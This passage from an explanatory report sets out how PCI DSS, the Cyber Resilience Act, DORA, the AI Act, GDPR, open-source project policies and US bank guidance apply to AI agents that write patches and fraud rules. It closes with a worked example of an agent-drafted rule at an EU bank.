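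The standard doesn't settle who the author is when an agent writes the code. If an employee describes a bug and then reads the agent's patch, the company could call the agent the author and the employee the independent reviewer. It is safer to treat the employee as the author and find another reviewer, because the employee chose the explanation of the bug that the agent worked from. In 1Password's experiment, wrong explanations often led to bad patches.

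These requirements create an incentive to rely only on automated review, because adding a manual review means also adding a second reader and management approval. But another requirement covers every change to live systems, however the company reviewed it. According to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, the company must record the reason for the change and its effect on security, test the change, have a procedure for returning to a secure state, and obtain "documented change approval by authorized parties".

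That phrase doesn't expressly exclude software. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is guidance and not part of the standard, covers most of what the phrase leaves open. It says an AI system shouldn't give management-level approval because it can't accept responsibility. A company may use AI for each step of writing, testing and deploying software, but shouldn't automate the whole chain. The person in charge can still approve changes in bulk. For installing patches across a network, the guidance allows anything from a blanket approval to a separate one for each system, depending on the risk.

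Whether a fraud rule counts as custom software depends on its form. Lithic's rules are TypeScript programs, so the code review requirement would apply to a similar rule on systems that handle card data or connect to them. A one-line condition in a rule engine looks more like a setting, which would need change approval but not code review.

### EU law on vulnerabilities and system changes

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Under the dates set at its adoption, the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. From December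 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and regularly test and review their products' security.

None of these duties requires a person to approve a patch. A manufacturer could let agents write, review and release its fixes and still comply, provided the fixes worked. But it is still responsible for the product, and a patch that blocks one attack but leaves the vulnerability open doesn't fulfil the duty to fix it.

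The Act may also add to the work of volunteer maintainers. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Maintainers will then receive some agent-written patches from companies that are legally required to send them.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to requiring a second person. It has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out the detailed rules, requires the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it.

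A function is a part of the organisation, and DORA doesn't explicitly require a person to give each approval. A reviewing agent run by the fraud team that requested the rule would fail the independence test. An agent run by a separate risk team is a harder case, because the bank's management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and a supervisor could reasonably ask which person decided that the agent's verdict was good enough. The bank would have a better answer if a person had approved a class of changes and the agent only checked whether each change met the conditions.

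Under DORA, a firm can also make an emergency change through a special procedure with adequate safeguards, and document, reassess and approve it afterwards.

### Rules for contributions to open-source projects

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted patches, but a person must sign them. Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation on coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model and any specialised analysis tools.

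The person who prompted the agent can sign the patch, because the signer doesn't have to be independent. The kernel's maintainers provide the independent check. A reviewing agent can help the signer or the maintainers, but it can't replace the signer.

Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system maintained by volunteers, is stricter. In April 2024 its council voted to forbid contributions created with the help of language-model tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. Under that rule, human review can't make an agent-written patch acceptable. The ban covers Gentoo's own work but not the outside software it packages, so an agent-written fix accepted by the Linux kernel can still reach Gentoo's users.

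Other projects leave the code alone and change the incentives, as curl did when it stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) can't impose rules on projects, but it advises many of them. In its 2026 guide, Wheeler recommends planning for AI-written fixes that are incomplete or do new damage. He compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write straightforward code but have trouble with complex situations and a project's particular context. If he is right, a security expert from outside the project is a poor substitute for a maintainer, because the outsider may also lack that context.

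OpenSSF's *AI, Software Development, Security, Tips, and the Future (Part 2)* advises developers to give the AI system the input that triggers the bug, have it write a plan, and edit that plan before the AI changes any code. It also advises them to work in small steps, reviewing each one and saving it so that it is easy to undo. This gives the reviewer less to judge at a time and can stop a wrong idea before it becomes a large patch. However, it requires a person to stay involved throughout, so it saves much less time than an agent working alone could.

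The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for running software in the cloud, recommends in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that a person review AI-made reports and patches before filing them with other people's projects. This moves work from the maintainer to the finder, who decides how many reports to produce. That matters because no human team can match the speed at which language models now find vulnerabilities and generate patches, as Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) point out in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*.

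### Fraud detection under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but the list reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

An agent that writes rules to block suspicious payments doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, so the fraud-detection exception matters mainly for systems that do both. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, a system is not high-risk if its main intended use is fraud detection. Life and health insurers have no equivalent exception. An insurer's system that both assesses customers' risk and detects fraud is high-risk unless the fraud detection is really a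 separate system.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, the class depends on the system's purpose, and human involvement is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too heavily, override its results and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an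 agent can't fill that role.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight among the reasons for the changes.

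Fraud teams have a lighter duty even if their systems are not high-risk. Companies that use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the amendment dropped that requirement as too burdensome, especially for small companies. A bank could use these measures to teach reviewers about the mistakes agents commonly make in fraud rules, but the duty does not require the bank to measure how many mistakes the reviewers then catch.

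### Approving a rule and reviewing a blocked payment

A person can approve a fraud rule once or examine every payment it blocks, which takes far more time. DORA and PCI DSS concern approval of the rule, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns decisions about individual payments. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a rule blocks a payment and nobody examines that payment, the decision about the customer is automated, regardless of whether an analyst or an agent wrote the rule or how many people approved it.

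It is harder to judge whether the effect is significant. Freezing someone's only account for a week probably is significant, while declining one purchase that the customer can make with another card probably isn't. Many cases fall in between, such as a declined payment for a flight that then sells out. A bank that can't tell these cases apart in advance would do well to give every blocked customer the same safeguards.

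Article 22 of the GDPR allows a significant automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. The regulation's introductory text gives fraud monitoring as one purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

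A reviewing AI agent can't meet the requirement for human intervention, and a person who always confirms the system's result may not meet it either. EU data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, a bank whose staff confirm hundreds of flags a day without investigating them would probably still be making automated decisions. In a similar US case, the CFPB accused Bank of America of rejecting claims based on its fraud filter alone.

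The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a bank should check for amendments before relying on the original text.

### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with two other agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical examination of a model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance refers to individuals, so a reviewing agent could support these experts but not replace them.

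The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

Agent-written fraud rules also largely fall outside the guidance. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover the agent. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which describes most simple fraud rules. The status of a rule from SR-Fraud is less clear, because the rule must pass a statistical test to enter the live set. The test looks more like a model than the rule does, since it estimates how precise the rule is likely to be. If a rule uses a risk score, the guidance covers the model behind the score unless that model is generative or agentic.

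The guidance leaves the controls for anything outside its scope to the bank's own risk management. The agencies also plan to request information on banks' use of AI models, including agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Banks should validate the models the guidance does cover before first use, but they may make exceptions for urgent business needs. A bank that makes an exception should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could sensibly treat an emergency fraud rule the same way.

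### An agent's rule at a European bank

Suppose thieves are using stolen card details to buy gift cards online, and an analyst at a bank in the EU asks an agent for a rule. The agent drafts one that blocks purchases above €150 at online gift-card shops if the cardholder's phone number changed in the past 24 hours. A backtest predicts 400 blocked payments a day. The bank's rule engine handles card data, so PCI DSS and DORA apply. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply, because the agent's only purpose is fraud detection.

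| Decision | Who has to make it | What the bank should record |
|---|---|---|
| Put the rule into force | Under DORA, a function independent of those that request and install the rule | Purpose, scope, timing, test results, effect on security, plan for undoing the change, and who approved which version |
| Release the rule's code, if it counts as custom software | Under PCI DSS, a reviewer other than the author and a release manager who is neither, unless the review is automated | What the review found, what the bank corrected, and both approvals |
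| Let the rule block payments without a person | Under the GDPR, the bank, with its data protection officer's advice if it needs a formal impact assessment | Which exception in Article 22 applies, the likely effects on customers, and the safeguards |
| Block a particular payment | Nobody in advance | The version of the rule, the data that matched, and the time |
| Answer a customer who contests a block | A person with authority to reverse it | The customer's account, the decision, and the reasons |

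If the rule is a simple setting, two people can be enough. The analyst requests and installs it, and someone from an independent function approves it. If the rule is custom software and the bank reviews the code manually, a third person has to read the code. The independent approver can also serve as release manager.

Sardine's six-step release process would produce most of the record for the first decision. But the second specialist in that process could be on the same fraud team as the analyst, in which case DORA's independence requirement would probably disqualify that person as the approver.

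The agent can run the backtests, assemble the documents and check that the installed rule matches the approved version. The PCI guidance recommends keeping a log detailed enough to trace an agent's actions, with its prompts and reasoning where possible, and making one named person responsible for those actions. Under DORA, a bank that buys its rule engine from a vendor is still responsible for compliance.

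The person who handles a complaint about a blocked payment needs the record to show why the rule matched. Someone who changed their phone number that morning and wanted to buy a birthday present meets all of the rule's conditions. If the record contains only "blocked, suspected fraud", the reviewer can't tell this customer from a thief and will tend to confirm the block.

If the attack starts at two in the morning, the bank could let the agent activate a rule before anyone reviews it, under DORA's provisions for emergency changes. The bank should set conditions in advance, including a cap on blocked payments and an expiry time, and the independent function must assess and approve the change afterwards. The PCI guidance also allows AI to act without direct approval during an attack. Its examples are isolating systems and slowing network traffic, so it is less clear whether blocking customers'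 payments qualifies. It warns that attackers could exploit such powers to shut down a service, which in this case would mean tricking the agent into blocking honest customers.

Customers whose payments are blocked have the same rights at night as during the day. But the GDPR generally gives a company up to a month to respond to a request, so a bank can respond on time under the law and still be too late for the customer who needed the payment to go through.
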